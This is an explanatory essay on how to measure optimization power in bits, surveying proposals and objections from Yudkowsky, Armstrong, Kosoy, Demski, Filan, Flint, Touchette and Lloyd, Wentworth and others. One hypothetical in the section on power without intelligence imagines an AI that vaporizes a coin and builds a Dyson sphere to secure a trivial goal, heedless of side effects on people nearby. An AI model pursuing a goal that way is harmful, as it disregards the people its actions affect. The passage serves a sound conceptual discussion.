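Armstrong found a logical problem with removing the agent. Outcomes are final states of the whole world, so they include the agent. A tidy room with a robot in the corner is a different state from a tidy room that never had a robot. The default probabilities cover only worlds without the robot, so they don't cover the world the robot brings about. To find the probability of what the robot achieved, we first have to match each world with the robot to a world that is the same "apart from" the robot.

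The matching is easy for a room but much less clear for a system with huge effects, because a world that is the same apart from the system may be one that the system would never have allowed. Armstrong thought we would need some coarse-graining, which means grouping detailed states together and ignoring the differences within each group. For example, if we care only about tidiness, we can ignore the robot in the corner. But how we group the states affects which outcomes count as equally good, and therefore the number of bits.

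Another option is to randomize what the agent does instead of what happens to the world. Suppose someone has two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Pressing the first button scores an enormous number of bits when compared with all possible worlds, but only one bit when compared with a random press. The score still depends on how many buttons there are, so adding two more that deliver tacos would raise it to two bits.

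Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematics of AI alignment, developed a version that counts policies. A policy is a rule that selects the next action for every possible history of actions and observations. Kosoy gives simpler policies more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the policy.

Her measure, "goal-directed intelligence", also charges for the goal we attribute to the agent. A policy scores at least g if there is a utility function U, and a set of beliefs about the environment, such that every policy that does at least as well satisfies

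K(policy) ≥ K(U) + D + g

where K is Kolmogorov complexity and D is the cost of the beliefs, meaning how far they depart from a standard starting point that favours simple environments. Suppose a program needs at least 1,000 bits to play a game as well as a certain agent does. If the goal takes 200 bits to write down and the beliefs cost another 100, the agent scores 700.

If the goal and the beliefs are fixed in advance, Kosoy's g is essentially Yudkowsky's measure, with policies in place of outcomes. Hanson complained that we can explain any behaviour as the optimization of something. We can always invent a utility function that rewards a system for doing exactly what it does. Kosoy's g answers this complaint by subtracting K(U), the complexity of the utility function. The invented function has to include a description of the behaviour, so K(U) is about as large as K(policy) and g is about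 zero.

No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Its value also depends on the programming language, although switching languages changes every score by at most a fixed number of bits. Kosoy also proposed a version that counts running time and memory as well as program length, which requires someone to decide how much weight to give each.

We could apply the same simplicity weighting directly to outcomes, which is close to what Tyler suggested. This would handle the printer example, because 0 has a short description however many digits are available. But a simple outcome need not be physically likely. If ten million fair coins all landed heads, the outcome would score ten million bits against ordinary chance. Under simplicity weighting it would score perhaps a few dozen, because "ten million heads" is a short description.

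### The surprise of someone who expects no optimizer

Yudkowsky leaned toward a base distribution made of beliefs. He described the bits as a measure of how surprised we would be by a result if we thought no optimization process was around. For example, someone who climbs a hill expecting a forest and finds a grid of suburban houses is surprised in this way, and quickly concludes that somebody planned them.

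To reach that conclusion properly, we also need to know how likely the result would be with an optimizer present. The measure in bits doesn't include that probability, which was the commenter's point in comparing it with p-values.

Bits can still be a good guide under some assumptions. Suppose an optimizer, if present, is equally likely to score in each one-bit band from 0 to 100 bits. A result between 10 and 11 bits then has a probability of 1 in 100 with an optimizer and 1 in 2,048 without one, so it favours an optimizer by about 20 to 1. A result between 20 and 21 bits favours one by about 21,000 to 1. Each further bit doubles the ratio, which is how Yudkowsky wanted the evidence to work.

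A commenter replying to Armstrong proposed a measure that uses these likelihoods from the start. It treats the process as if it had drawn N options at random and kept the best, then asks which values of N would make the observed result likely. If the result is exactly at the boundary of the best 1 in 1,024, the best-fitting N is about 1,024, which agrees with a score of 10 bits. But an N of 512 would make that result more than 80% as likely, so we can't determine precisely how powerful the process is from a single result.

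We also don't usually know the ranking in advance. Yudkowsky wrote that when we suspect a mind is at work but don't know what it wants, we use some of the evidence to infer its preferences and some to infer its power. Only the remaining evidence can support the idea that the mind exists. It would be cheating to look at a result, choose the ranking that makes it look best, and count all its bits as evidence of a mind.

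### Forgetting the driver

The Bayesian reading works best when we are unsure at first whether an optimizer is present, and is harder to apply to one we already know about. Abram Demski's *Meaning and Agency* (2023) discusses Yudkowsky's example of being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive.

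We could measure the friend's optimization by comparing the trip with one in which the car turns at random. If there are twelve junctions with three exits each, and only one route gets to the airport in time, random turns succeed once in 531,441 tries, so the friend scores about 19 bits.

But Yudkowsky believes that his friend knows the way, so he doesn't expect random turns. If we generate imaginary trips from his beliefs, the turns vary but the car still reaches the airport, so arriving scores close to zero bits. To get the 19 bits, he has to ignore the friend's aims and knowledge while keeping his beliefs about the roads and the car. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector" to identify what to ignore. He therefore considers the measure a check to run on agents we have already located, not a way to find them.

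One commenter didn't find such forgetting strange, since we can judge a friend's competence by imagining what a typical person would do in the same situation. Demski agreed that it is often clear what to remove, but doubted that a satisfying mathematical version exists. Comparing the friend with a typical person also lowers the score, possibly to only one or two bits, because most drivers would reach the airport too, perhaps a few minutes later.

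*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* (2022), a research note that Demski worked on with three others, describes the same tension in terms of targets. We think of a strong optimizer as something with a high probability of hitting a narrow target. If "narrow" means improbable, the target stops being narrow once we believe the optimizer is there. The four considered using a "default" probability instead, but weren't sure it made sense. They found it easier to handle cases where we are unsure whether an optimizer is present, because our beliefs then already include what would happen without one.

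Demski's own alternative uses no baseline. Roughly, we see something as an agent on a given matter if learning its choice would lead us to choose the same thing. A commenter objected that children are plainly agents, even to an adult who does everything better than they do. Demski replied that children surprise him often enough to qualify, and that in harder cases we should judge from the viewpoint of an observer with less time or information.

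Garrett Baker, another alignment researcher, objected more generally in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that if the bits measure surprise, then learning how an agent works makes it less of an optimizer. A programmer who writes an optimization algorithm and knows where it will end up would have to conclude that it doesn't optimize at all.

Altair replied that Baker had misunderstood what the surprise is conditional on. The measure is meant as "a direct application of Bayes", calculated as if no optimizer were present even when we know that one is. Knowing the algorithm makes its result less surprising to the programmer, but doesn't change how surprising the result would be without the algorithm. Baker answered that this was like defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair then explained that he defines optimization as movement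 up an ordering, and that the bits measure how much of it there is, just as objects have length but aren't defined by it.

His reply keeps the concept usable, but the number of bits still depends on the observer. People with different beliefs about the unoptimized world can calculate different numbers for the same event, and they have no equivalent of a ruler to settle the matter. Dovetail, a research group that studies agents, makes a similar distinction in its terminology. It calls a system optimizing if the system moves up an ordering of states, but measures the change in bits only if those states have been given probabilities.

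If we become more confident that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot, and lower the chance of its being tidy from 1 in 2,048 to 1 in 4,096, the robot's score rises from 11 bits to 12. If we become certain, the score is infinite. Complete knowledge would reduce the score to zero, as Baker feared, if we included the robot in the prediction, but it can raise the score if we leave the robot out. One participant suggested replacing the imagined world with an experiment in which we set up the same messy room twice and put the robot in it only once. This would work for a room, but we can't run the history of the world twice.

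In *Draft inferring minimizers*, Altair explores whether Kolmogorov complexity could provide an objective test for optimization. The appeal is that a state's complexity doesn't depend on what anyone believes about it. For example, an ice cube has a shorter complete description than the same amount of liquid water. But such a test would answer a different question from Yudkowsky's, which is what would have happened without optimization.

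### Coins, planets and bottle caps

A coin that lands heads 100 times in a row scores 100 bits when measured against a fair coin. If we know that it has two heads, the unoptimized probability of this result is 1, so it scores 0 bits. Yudkowsky's rule of preferring the shorter explanation also excludes the coin as an optimizer.

He thought it is useful to talk about optimization when we can predict a narrow final result but the system is too easily disturbed for us to predict the steps in between. Whether such talk is useful therefore depends on who is predicting. He granted that a sufficiently powerful mind might model human brains as machinery and never need to think of people as wanting anything.

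A commenter asked whether the principle of least action would count as infinitely intelligent. Under this principle of physics, a moving body in simple cases takes the path with the smallest value of a quantity called the action. The commenter couldn't predict the paths of several planets pulling on one another, but once shown the true paths, he found that they had less action than his best guess, much as Kasparov's moves beat the ones the commenter would have thought of. Among all conceivable paths, the one with the least action is a single point in a continuum, so it scores infinitely many bits. But planets follow such paths whether or not anyone is optimizing, and if the base distribution includes the laws of motion, the score is zero.

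Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, raised a harder case in 2018, using an example that Demski had suggested. We might measure how much a system optimizes something by how much more of it there is than if the system were absent or behaved at random. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle. If an open bottle would stay full for a month only once in a thousand times, the cap scores about 10 bits, even though it is just a rigid piece of plastic.

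Filan admitted that Yudkowsky could exclude the cap with the same rule that excludes the coin, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than "an optimizer of water retention". This made him uncomfortable, because a clumsy search program might also be easier to predict from its source code than from its goal, yet it should surely still count as an optimizer. He therefore added the example of his own liver, which is difficult to describe. Without it he would die and earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would leave him much richer. A test that compares a system with its absence or with random behaviour would therefore count his liver as an optimizer of his bank balance.

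One reader replied that caps and livers are products of optimizers, manufacturers and natural selection respectively, and proposed a test for whether something lies "downstream" of an optimizer. Filan answered that by this test the Earth's crust would lie downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be none without the crust. He thought a better definition would have to look at a system's internal workings. We can tell that gradient ascent, which repeatedly takes small uphill steps, is an optimization algorithm without running it and comparing outcomes, because we can see that each step improves the objective.

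The test can also miss real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan borrowed a thought experiment that philosophers use against the claim that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. In the standard story, someone commits a murder by her own choice, unaware that a bystander would have forced her to do it if she had hesitated. Similarly, a second robot might wait outside the messy room and tidy it if the first one fails. The room would then be tidy with or without the first robot, so the first robot's score would fall from 11 bits to zero even though it does the same work.

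### A definition based on disturbance

Alex Flint, another AI safety researcher, proposed in 2020 that we stop separating the optimizer from the thing it optimizes. He defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states, called the basin of attraction, into a smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, say 1, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (x² − 2)². If someone changes the guess while the program is running, the next steps bring it back toward the answer. Flint compares this to builders shut in a chamber with their materials and a blueprint. If we remove a wall at night, they rebuild it in the morning. Billiard balls don't recover in this way, because moving one while they are bouncing around changes where they all come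 to rest. A satellite doesn't either, since it stays in its new orbit after a push.

This definition handles several of the difficult cases. The bottle cap doesn't qualify, because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, and a molecule moved outside has no tendency to return. Planets have no tendency to return to their old orbits either. A standby robot poses no problem for the definition, since a room with two robots is harder to keep untidy. Flint thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the liver is an optimizer. A person earning money in an economy forms an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of that system, as a fuel pump is a necessary part of a moving car.

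Flint's definition also avoids the problem of forgetting the driver, as Demski acknowledged, because it doesn't require imagining the system with the agent removed. But the definition is very inclusive. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, though only weakly. By the same reasoning, so does a two-headed coin that lands heads however we knock it in mid-air. One commenter added the example of a metal bar whose temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern.

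Flint accepts that optimization comes in degrees, and grades it by the variety and size of the disturbances a system can survive. A robot moving a ball to the bottom of a valley can lift it over a barrier that would stop a ball rolling on its own. But the robot also adds new weaknesses, since changing one critical bit in its memory might disable it. Flint gives no rule for weighing the added robustness against the new weaknesses, so his scale cannot simply replace measuring optimization in bits.

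Some processes fit the definition badly. A program that finds a minimum by solving an equation in one step seems to optimize, yet it has no intermediate guess to disturb. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no fixed set of target states, because a higher speed would always be better. Commenters suggested ranking states instead of drawing a sharp boundary around the target, which brings the definition closer to Yudkowsky's.

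Requiring the target set to be smaller than the basin also brings back the printer problem. Adam Gleave, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that we can add dummy variables to any system's description and have them reset to zero at every step. Ten dummy switches multiply the number of starting states by 1,024 and leave the number of target states unchanged. If we measured optimization by the ratio of the two, the system would gain 10 bits without doing anything new.

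*Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* avoids this problem by treating the space of states as the possibilities that some observer has in mind, since the observer has no reason to include the dummy switches. An arbitrary space has no standard notion of size, so the observer's probabilities can also determine how small the target is. But using those probabilities again requires choosing a base distribution and deciding whether the observer already knows that an optimizer is there.

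## Why bits are not difficulty, complexity or intelligence

In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described two tasks that each call for a string of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. In the second, the string has to sound like a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file.

Only two strings solve the first task, all zeros and all ones. If every string is equally likely, producing either one scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings would make a pleasant song, so the second task scores less. For example, if we could change a million of the bits in a good recording in any combination without spoiling it, the score would be at most 9,000,000 bits. Yet a few lines of code can solve the first task almost instantly, and Ord thought that anything able to produce the song was doing more of the work of intelligence.

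### Difficulty and feedback

Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because we immediately think of a program much shorter than ten million bits and don't notice the effort of inventing it. A duller mind might have to adjust the bits one at a time, and another kind of mind might find it very easy to sing MP3 files. If both tasks meant submitting random strings to a black box that reports only success or failure, the uniform string would be harder to find than the song.

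Yudkowsky separated optimization from "impressiveness", meaning how remarkable a solution seems to a human, and thought impressiveness should be defined in terms of optimization. A solution that is obvious to us doesn't impress us, even if a chimpanzee or a snail would never find it. We also tend to give a programmer credit once for a program that solves a thousand problems, whereas every solution adds to the total in bits. Deep Blue, for example, had to search for good moves in every game, though its programmers did their work only once. Yudkowsky thought people in 2008 still said that AI had made no progress partly because they were looking at tasks so easy for humans that success would hardly have impressed them.

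Ord raised his two tasks again in the comments on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. A commenter who replied agreed with Yudkowsky about a box that answers only "good" or "bad". But if the box grades each string on a scale, and the searcher can learn from the grades, the uniform string is again much easier to find than the song.

Suppose a combination lock has 100 switches, each either up or down, and only one setting opens it. If nothing happens until all 100 switches are right, we may have to try all 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or about 10³⁰. At a billion tries a second, that would take about 40 trillion years. If a light beside each switch shows whether that switch is right, we need at most 100 changes. Opening the lock scores 100 bits with or without this feedback, because one setting in 2¹⁰⁰ opens it either way.

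There are many cases in between. If the switches come in ten groups of ten, and each group has a light that comes on when all its switches are right, 1,024 tries are enough, because we can run through the settings of all ten groups at the same time. Natural selection also relies on rewards for partial success.

Feedback can also mislead a search. Another commenter compared climbing a lone hill with finding the highest peak in a mountain range. If the two summits are equally rare among the points on their maps, reaching either one scores the same number of bits. But someone who always walks uphill will reach the top of the hill, but will probably get stuck on a minor peak in the mountains. Yudkowsky answered that this was about effort, which he wasn't trying to measure. Effort depends on the search method, and one method may stall on a problem that another solves immediately.

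A comment on *How to measure optimisation power* compares subtraction with Boolean satisfiability, the problem of setting each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Suppose the subtraction has one right answer among 2¹⁰⁰ possible numbers, and the formula has one right answer among the 2¹⁰⁰ ways of setting its 100 variables. Both tasks then score 100 bits. Any computer can subtract, but no known method solves every formula quickly as formulas grow. The commenter concluded that we can learn little about how sophisticated an algorithm is from the chance that a random guess succeeds.

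That conclusion is hard to dispute, and Yudkowsky didn't dispute it. It means we can't infer from a large number of bits that a result was hard to achieve, unless we also know what feedback and methods were available. One reader who returned to the 2008 post years later admitted to having long confused "power" with "effort". This reader used "power" for the effect a mind has on the world, whatever goes on inside it, and "effort" for the resources a particular search uses, such as the number of steps multiplied by the resources used in each.

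### Size and description length

A target's description length is the length in bits of the shortest description that picks it out. The target in Ord's first task has a very short description, since "all the same" covers both solutions. This is why we find the task easy, but the description's length is unrelated to the target's size.

If we choose 512 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings at random as the target, a random string falls in the target half the time, so hitting it scores one bit. Describing the target, however, almost always takes at least 1,000 bits. There are about 2¹⁰¹⁹ possible targets and fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one target in 400,000 has a description that short. For 100-bit strings, describing a random half takes about 10³⁰ bits, far more than all the world's computers can store.

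| Target among 100-bit strings | Bits of optimization | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| The string of 100 zeros | 100 | A few words |
| One string chosen at random | 100 | About 100 bits |
| Every string that starts with 1 | 1 | A few words |
| Half the strings, chosen at random | 1 | About 10³⁰ bits |

The most complex targets are not small. A target of one 100-bit string never takes much more than 100 bits to describe, because we can write the string out. A target that takes 10,000 bits to describe must contain at least about 100 such strings, because otherwise we could describe it in fewer bits by listing them. Many writers have argued that human values are complex, but showing that a goal is complex doesn't show that few outcomes satisfy it.

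A target with a short description can still be hard to hit. The answer to a logical puzzle can be described briefly as "the values that make this formula true", followed by the formula, but finding those values may take a very long time. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a short program counts as a short description even if it would take a trillion years to finish.

### How far the probabilities have to move

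Although the size of a target doesn't determine how hard it is to hit, it does limit how little a process can change the probabilities and still hit it regularly. Let p be the target region's probability under the base distribution, and let s be its probability once the process is at work. The outcome distribution must then differ from the base distribution by at least

s log₂(s/p) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − p))

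bits. This quantity is called the binary relative entropy of s and p. The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, taken the other way round from Garrabrant's measure.

The bound holds because grouping outcomes into hits and misses can hide differences between two distributions but can't create any. The full distributions therefore differ by at least as much as the chances of a hit and a miss do. The difference is exactly this minimum if the process makes hits more likely without changing the relative chances among the hits or among the misses.

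For a 100-bit target, p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the process succeeds half the time, the first term is half of 99, or 49.5, and the second is almost exactly −0.5, so the distributions differ by at least 49 bits. The minimum rises to 89.5 bits if the process succeeds nine times in ten, and to 100 if it never fails. If it succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the minimum is less than one bit, even though each success is a 100-bit event.

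This bound applies to any process, with or without a mind, and it makes precise the idea that nothing reliably hits a tiny target by accident. But it doesn't measure how much work the process takes. If the lock has a lever that puts all 100 switches in the right position, someone who pulls it changes the probabilities by 100 bits in a second. The bound is also just a minimum. A machine that always puts 49 of the switches in the wrong position changes the probabilities by 49 bits and never opens the lock.

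### What observation can buy

Someone who pulls the lever doesn't need to look at the switches first. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd studied how much a controller has to observe when no such lever exists. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), they compared open-loop controllers, which act without observing the system, with closed-loop controllers, which observe it before acting. Ear plugs are open-loop because they muffle every sound the same way, while noise-cancelling headphones are closed-loop because they have to detect a sound to cancel it.

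Touchette and Lloyd measured success by how far the system's entropy falls, which is how much more predictable its state becomes. They proved that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

where ΔH(closed) is the fall in entropy that a controller achieves by observing, and ΔH(open) is the largest fall that any controller could achieve blind. I is the mutual information between the system's starting state and the controller's action, meaning the number of bits we could learn about the starting state by seeing which action the controller chose. Each bit of observation therefore buys at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond the blind maximum.

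The proof treats a controller that observes the system's state as a collection of blind controllers, which act without observing it. Whenever the controller takes a given action, it does what a blind controller would do if faced only with the states that prompt that action. None of these blind steps can reduce entropy by more than the blind maximum. Narrowing down the states contributes a further reduction equal to the mutual information.

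Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* works through the simplest case, a random bit that a controller can either flip or leave alone. A controller that can't observe the bit can't reduce its entropy, because a flipped random bit is still random. A controller that observes the bit can flip every 1 and leave every 0, so the bit always ends at 0, and one bit of observation has removed one bit of entropy.

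We can extend this to a panel of 100 switches in random positions, where the goal is to have them all up and the controller can only flip switches. Flipping switches without observing them never reduces the entropy, so getting them all up for certain takes 100 bits of observation. Getting them all up half the time takes at least 49 bits. This matches the earlier figure because every setting was equally likely at the start, so the fall in entropy equals the divergence from the starting distribution.

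In other settings, the theorem can greatly underestimate how much a controller has seen. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, describes a game in which a computer picks a random five-bit string and a player then submits one. If the two match, the result is 00000. Otherwise, the result is the computer's string. A player who sees the first four bits and always guesses 1 for the last reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83, a reduction of 2.17 bits. A player who sees nothing can reduce it by at most 1 bit, so the theorem implies that the first player observed at least 1.17 bits, although that player actually observed 4.

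The estimate improves if wrong guesses are penalized. In a second version of the game, any wrong guess replaces the string with a random one other than 00000, and the blind maximum is zero. If the computer's string always ends in 1, the same player reduces the entropy from 4 bits to zero, and the theorem gives the correct figure of 4 bits.

The blind maximum covers every possible starting situation, not just the one the controller faces. Suppose that in the costly version of the game, the computer's string is equally likely to be either of two strings, neither of them 00000. A player who learns which one it is can make the result certain, but a player who has to guess is wrong half the time, and the scrambling raises the entropy from 1 bit to about 3.5. One bit of observation therefore lowers the final entropy by about 3.5 bits compared with acting blind in the same situation. The theorem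 still holds because a blind player could do perfectly well in a different situation, where the string is known in advance.

Reducing entropy also differs from getting what one wants. If the tidying robot could fill the room with concrete, it could make the room's final state perfectly predictable without looking at the room. The blind maximum would be so large that we could conclude nothing about how much an ordinary tidying robot observes. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), which applies similar ideas to reducing drag in turbulent flow, credits Delvenne and Sandberg with extending Touchette and Lloyd's analysis from entropy to a broader class of cost functions.

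In 2023, Wentworth asked whether one extra bit of observation could ever allow more than one extra bit of optimization. He measured optimization by control. We give a system a randomly chosen goal, let it act, and count how many bits we could learn about the goal from the outcome. For example, a system that can bring about any of 1,024 outcomes on demand has 10 bits of control.

One bit of observation can add far more than one bit of control. Suppose a system submits a 1,000-bit number, and a hidden bit decides whether odd or even numbers get through. Any number of the wrong kind turns into zero. A system that can see the hidden bit always submits a number that gets through, so it has 999 bits of control. A system that can't see it loses half its numbers and has only about 500 bits of control, roughly 499 fewer.

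Wentworth's main counterexample, built on suggestions by a commenter called Yair Halberstadt, is a password. A system sends a million-bit message that gets through only if it comes with the right 50-bit password. A system that has to guess the password has about a billionth of a bit of control, while one that has seen it has a million bits. Wentworth suggested, as a rough limit, that observing 50 bits should multiply a system's control by no more than about 2⁵⁰, because a system that can't observe them can still guess them correctly once in 2⁵⁰ times. The password example reaches that limit. Multiplication can't be the whole rule, however, because observing a single random bit can raise control from zero bits to one.

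One commenter thought the password was something of a cheat, because the world doesn't generally respond to magic words. Another replied that knowing which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, takes very few bits and lets people make huge amounts of food and explosives. The first commenter answered that this is knowledge of natural laws, which are so regular that a little information about them is very useful, rather than knowledge of the world's particular state. Somebody also had to build the lock, and anyone who later uses the password benefits from that work. The conjecture still fails, but these points suggest that large gains from small observations depend on how the surroundings are already arranged.

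Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, calculated how much we learn about an environment from seeing an optimal policy for it. The environment has n states, and in each one an agent can take any of m actions. The chance of moving to each state depends only on the current state and action. If we start by treating all possible sets of these chances as equally likely, seeing an optimal policy gives us exactly n log m bits of information about the environment. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits.

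The result is the same for every reward function that doesn't value all states equally, however ambitious or trivial the goal. One explanation is that, before we know anything about the environment, each of the mⁿ possible policies is equally likely to be the best one, so learning which one is best gives us the same amount of information whatever the agent's goal is.

### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence requires efficiency as well as bits, and he at first proposed to account for efficiency by dividing the bits by the resources used. Hanson replied that dividing by resources made little sense even if one accepted bits as a measure of output, and he wanted a production function instead.

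Yudkowsky partly agreed. He imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. The arithmetic of random guessing supports him. If each guess takes one operation, finding a 40-bit target takes about a trillion random guesses on average. Doubling the number of guesses adds only one bit, and an 80-bit target would take about a trillion trillion. The second mind must therefore be using a better method than random guessing, but the first might not be.

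He countered that Hanson's approach also involves division, since the rate at which output rises with an input is one small change divided by another. But he admitted that dividing by total resources was "handwaving", a reminder to take resources into account rather than a usable formula. He still wanted resources to count, so that natural selection wouldn't look as intelligent as human engineers. He thought engineers given the same 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would produce far better things than biology has. He would accept a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs of minds can't be ranked.

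Division also has practical problems. It works for interchangeable units, such as processor cycles, but a second copy of a file is worth little once we have the first. Yudkowsky asked how much someone uses and produces when they draw on a thousand unique memories to write one unique essay. The trade-offs a mind makes between resources don't help either. If a mind gives up two units of processing power for one unit of memory, an observer can't tell whether memory is twice as valuable or the mind uses its processors badly.

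A commenter added that we don't know how either of Yudkowsky's two minds would perform with the other's resources. A human brain given ten times as much memory might improve very little, or be overwhelmed. This seems the best argument for Hanson's side, because a production function would show how each mind's output changes as its resources grow, which a single ratio can't. A production function still needs a measure of output, though, and bits could serve as one, so the two proposals are more compatible than the exchange suggests.

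Tim Tyler, who had objected that the score depends on the size of the search space, also objected that it ignores the number of trials. Exhaustive search tries every possibility in turn, so it always finds the best answer eventually. Tyler saw no point in a measure called "optimization power" if a "brain-dead algorithm" gets the highest possible score.

Tyler pressed the point in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, where another participant replied that the measure takes time into account indirectly, because the bits depend on the outcome a system achieves. If an AI will be smashed in a year unless it produces something, and it spends that year on an unfinished exhaustive search, it scores zero. Tyler answered that ten minutes of exhaustive search would then score differently from ten years of it, so the measure isn't well defined until someone specifies the limits. The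 other participant accepted this for an algorithm in the abstract, but not for a complete system with its own code, hardware and power supply.

A program that makes a billion random guesses a second can expect to reach about 39 bits in ten minutes and 58 bits in ten years. Tyler was right that these are different scores for the same method. But the scores grow so slowly that random guessing will never open the 100-switch lock in practice. If something opens it in an afternoon, we can conclude that it did more than guess, but we still don't know whether it succeeded because of its intelligence, the lights beside the switches or a lever.

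### Power without intelligence, and intelligence without power

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined that somebody tells the village idiot the password of an enormous, abandoned online bank account. He can now bring about far more of what he wants than Einstein can, but nobody would call him more intelligent. His advantage comes from actions he can think of and Einstein can't, most of which begin with logging in to the account, rather than from physical strength or social position. Another reader suggested that wealth is a way of outsourcing intelligence, as when we buy a phone designed by clever engineers. That explains how money gets results, but it also means the owner's bits may reflect other people's intelligence.

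The reverse case is a brilliant AI on a computer with plenty of sensors and electricity but no internet connection, no robot arm and nobody to talk to. It can make plans but can't act on them, so it scores zero bits. One reader asked whether Deep Blue would stop being intelligent if nobody moved its pieces. Another asked how anyone could then tell it apart from a heavy metal box, and a third joked that a tree near his home was an excellent chess player with no way to communicate. The comparison holds if outcomes are the only evidence allowed. But someone who could read Deep Blue's program would see that it can play chess, and would find no such ability by examining the tree.

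Another commenter proposed an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads the next time someone flips it. The coin already had about an even chance of landing tails, so the AI can score at most about one bit. It scores no higher if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around a star, to power an endless search of the universe for signs that the coin survived. This is because the AI's ranking distinguishes only between heads and not heads. The bits don't include the side effects, which matter much more than the coin to anyone living near that star.

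A similar problem arises with people who are easily satisfied. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* was reluctant to say that someone who is perfectly happy watching television at home has a great deal of optimization power, even though a sofa, a working television and a contented viewer are extraordinarily rare among all possible arrangements of the world. The same commenter noted that picking up a bottle of water is trivial if one is within reach, but would be incredibly hard if we had to assemble the bottle from scattered atoms. In both examples, most of the bits come from things that existed before the person did anything.

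Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence deals with some of these cases by requiring success across many domains. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), he pointed out that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. The village idiot's password opens only one account, and Deep Blue could only play chess. But a bank balance is also useful in many domains, so this requirement doesn't fully separate intelligence from wealth.

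Measuring intelligence also requires choosing which domains to include. Ord asked for an example that would measure intelligence and not just optimization power. He assumed that Yudkowsky couldn't mean all possible domains, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that no search method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal definition of intelligence averages performance over environments generated by random computer programs, so simpler environments count for more. No computer can calculate that average exactly, and someone still has to choose how to weight the environments.

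In a 2013 paper on "foom", the rapid self-improvement he had debated with Hanson, Yudkowsky warned that his measure might not suit the subject. He had invented it for other purposes, and most historical evidence doesn't correspond directly to the narrowness of a target. For example, we know how long human ancestors took to evolve larger brains, but not how many bits of optimization each step required. He suggested that it might be better to start with a deliberately loose description of intelligence as whatever comes out of brains that can play chess, invent guns and work out gravity from lights in the sky.

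### Bostrom's optimization power

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom uses "optimization power" in a different sense, to mean the amount of skilled design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. The effort can come from the system's developers, the rest of the world or the system itself. Bostrom divides this effort by the system's "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve, to get the rate at which its intelligence grows.

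This kind of optimization power is an input, while Yudkowsky's bits measure a result. Suppose a thousand excellent engineers spend a year trying to improve an AI and fail. They have applied a great deal of optimization power in Bostrom's sense, but they score zero bits because the AI is no better than it would have been without them. If one of them then fixes a misplaced minus sign and the AI becomes much more capable, that tiny effort may score a very large number of bits. People who talk about putting more "optimization pressure" on a system usually mean something closer to Bostrom's sense, such as more rounds of training or more attempts to choose from.

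## Tiny targets that selection reaches

Biologists have a measure with the same formula as Yudkowsky's, and they can estimate it by experiment for some molecules. Jack Szostak introduced this measure, "functional information", in 2003 to describe molecules such as RNA, a chain built from four kinds of chemical unit. *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (Hazen et al., 2007) applied it to any system that can take many configurations, some of which perform a function better than others.

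For a function x and a level of performance Eₓ,

I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ)

where F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all configurations that perform the function at least that well. If the function is binding to a certain molecule, Eₓ could be the strength of the bond. The function supplies the ranking, and the simplest base distribution makes every sequence equally likely. An RNA chain of 100 units has 4¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so its functional information lies between 0 and 200 bits. The same chain can score highly for one function and zero for another, and if no sequence performs a function at all, the score is undefined.

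The example in the 2007 paper is a ten-letter message that brings the fire department to a house at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. "FIREONMAIN" would probably work, and so might some misspellings. The paper's guess is that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible messages would succeed, which makes about 37 bits (the paper gives 36). Longer messages don't keep adding bits. Any string that starts with FIREATMAINSTANDMAPLEST works whatever letters follow, so each extra letter multiplies the number of working messages and the number of possible messages by the same factor. Extra digits did add bits in Armstrong's printer example, because only one number was ever good enough.

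Nobody has counted fire messages, but Hazen and colleagues could sample more rigorously in Avida, a simulated world of small computer programs that copy themselves and mutate. Among random programs of about 100 instructions, roughly one in 1,000 could perform any logic or arithmetic, which is 10 bits. They also counted how many times random 300-instruction programs performed one logic operation. The bits mostly rose smoothly with the number of repetitions, but jumped between 48 and 49 and again between 58 and 59. Hazen and colleagues suspect that each jump marks the most repetitions that one class of solutions can achieve, beyond which only rarer designs work.

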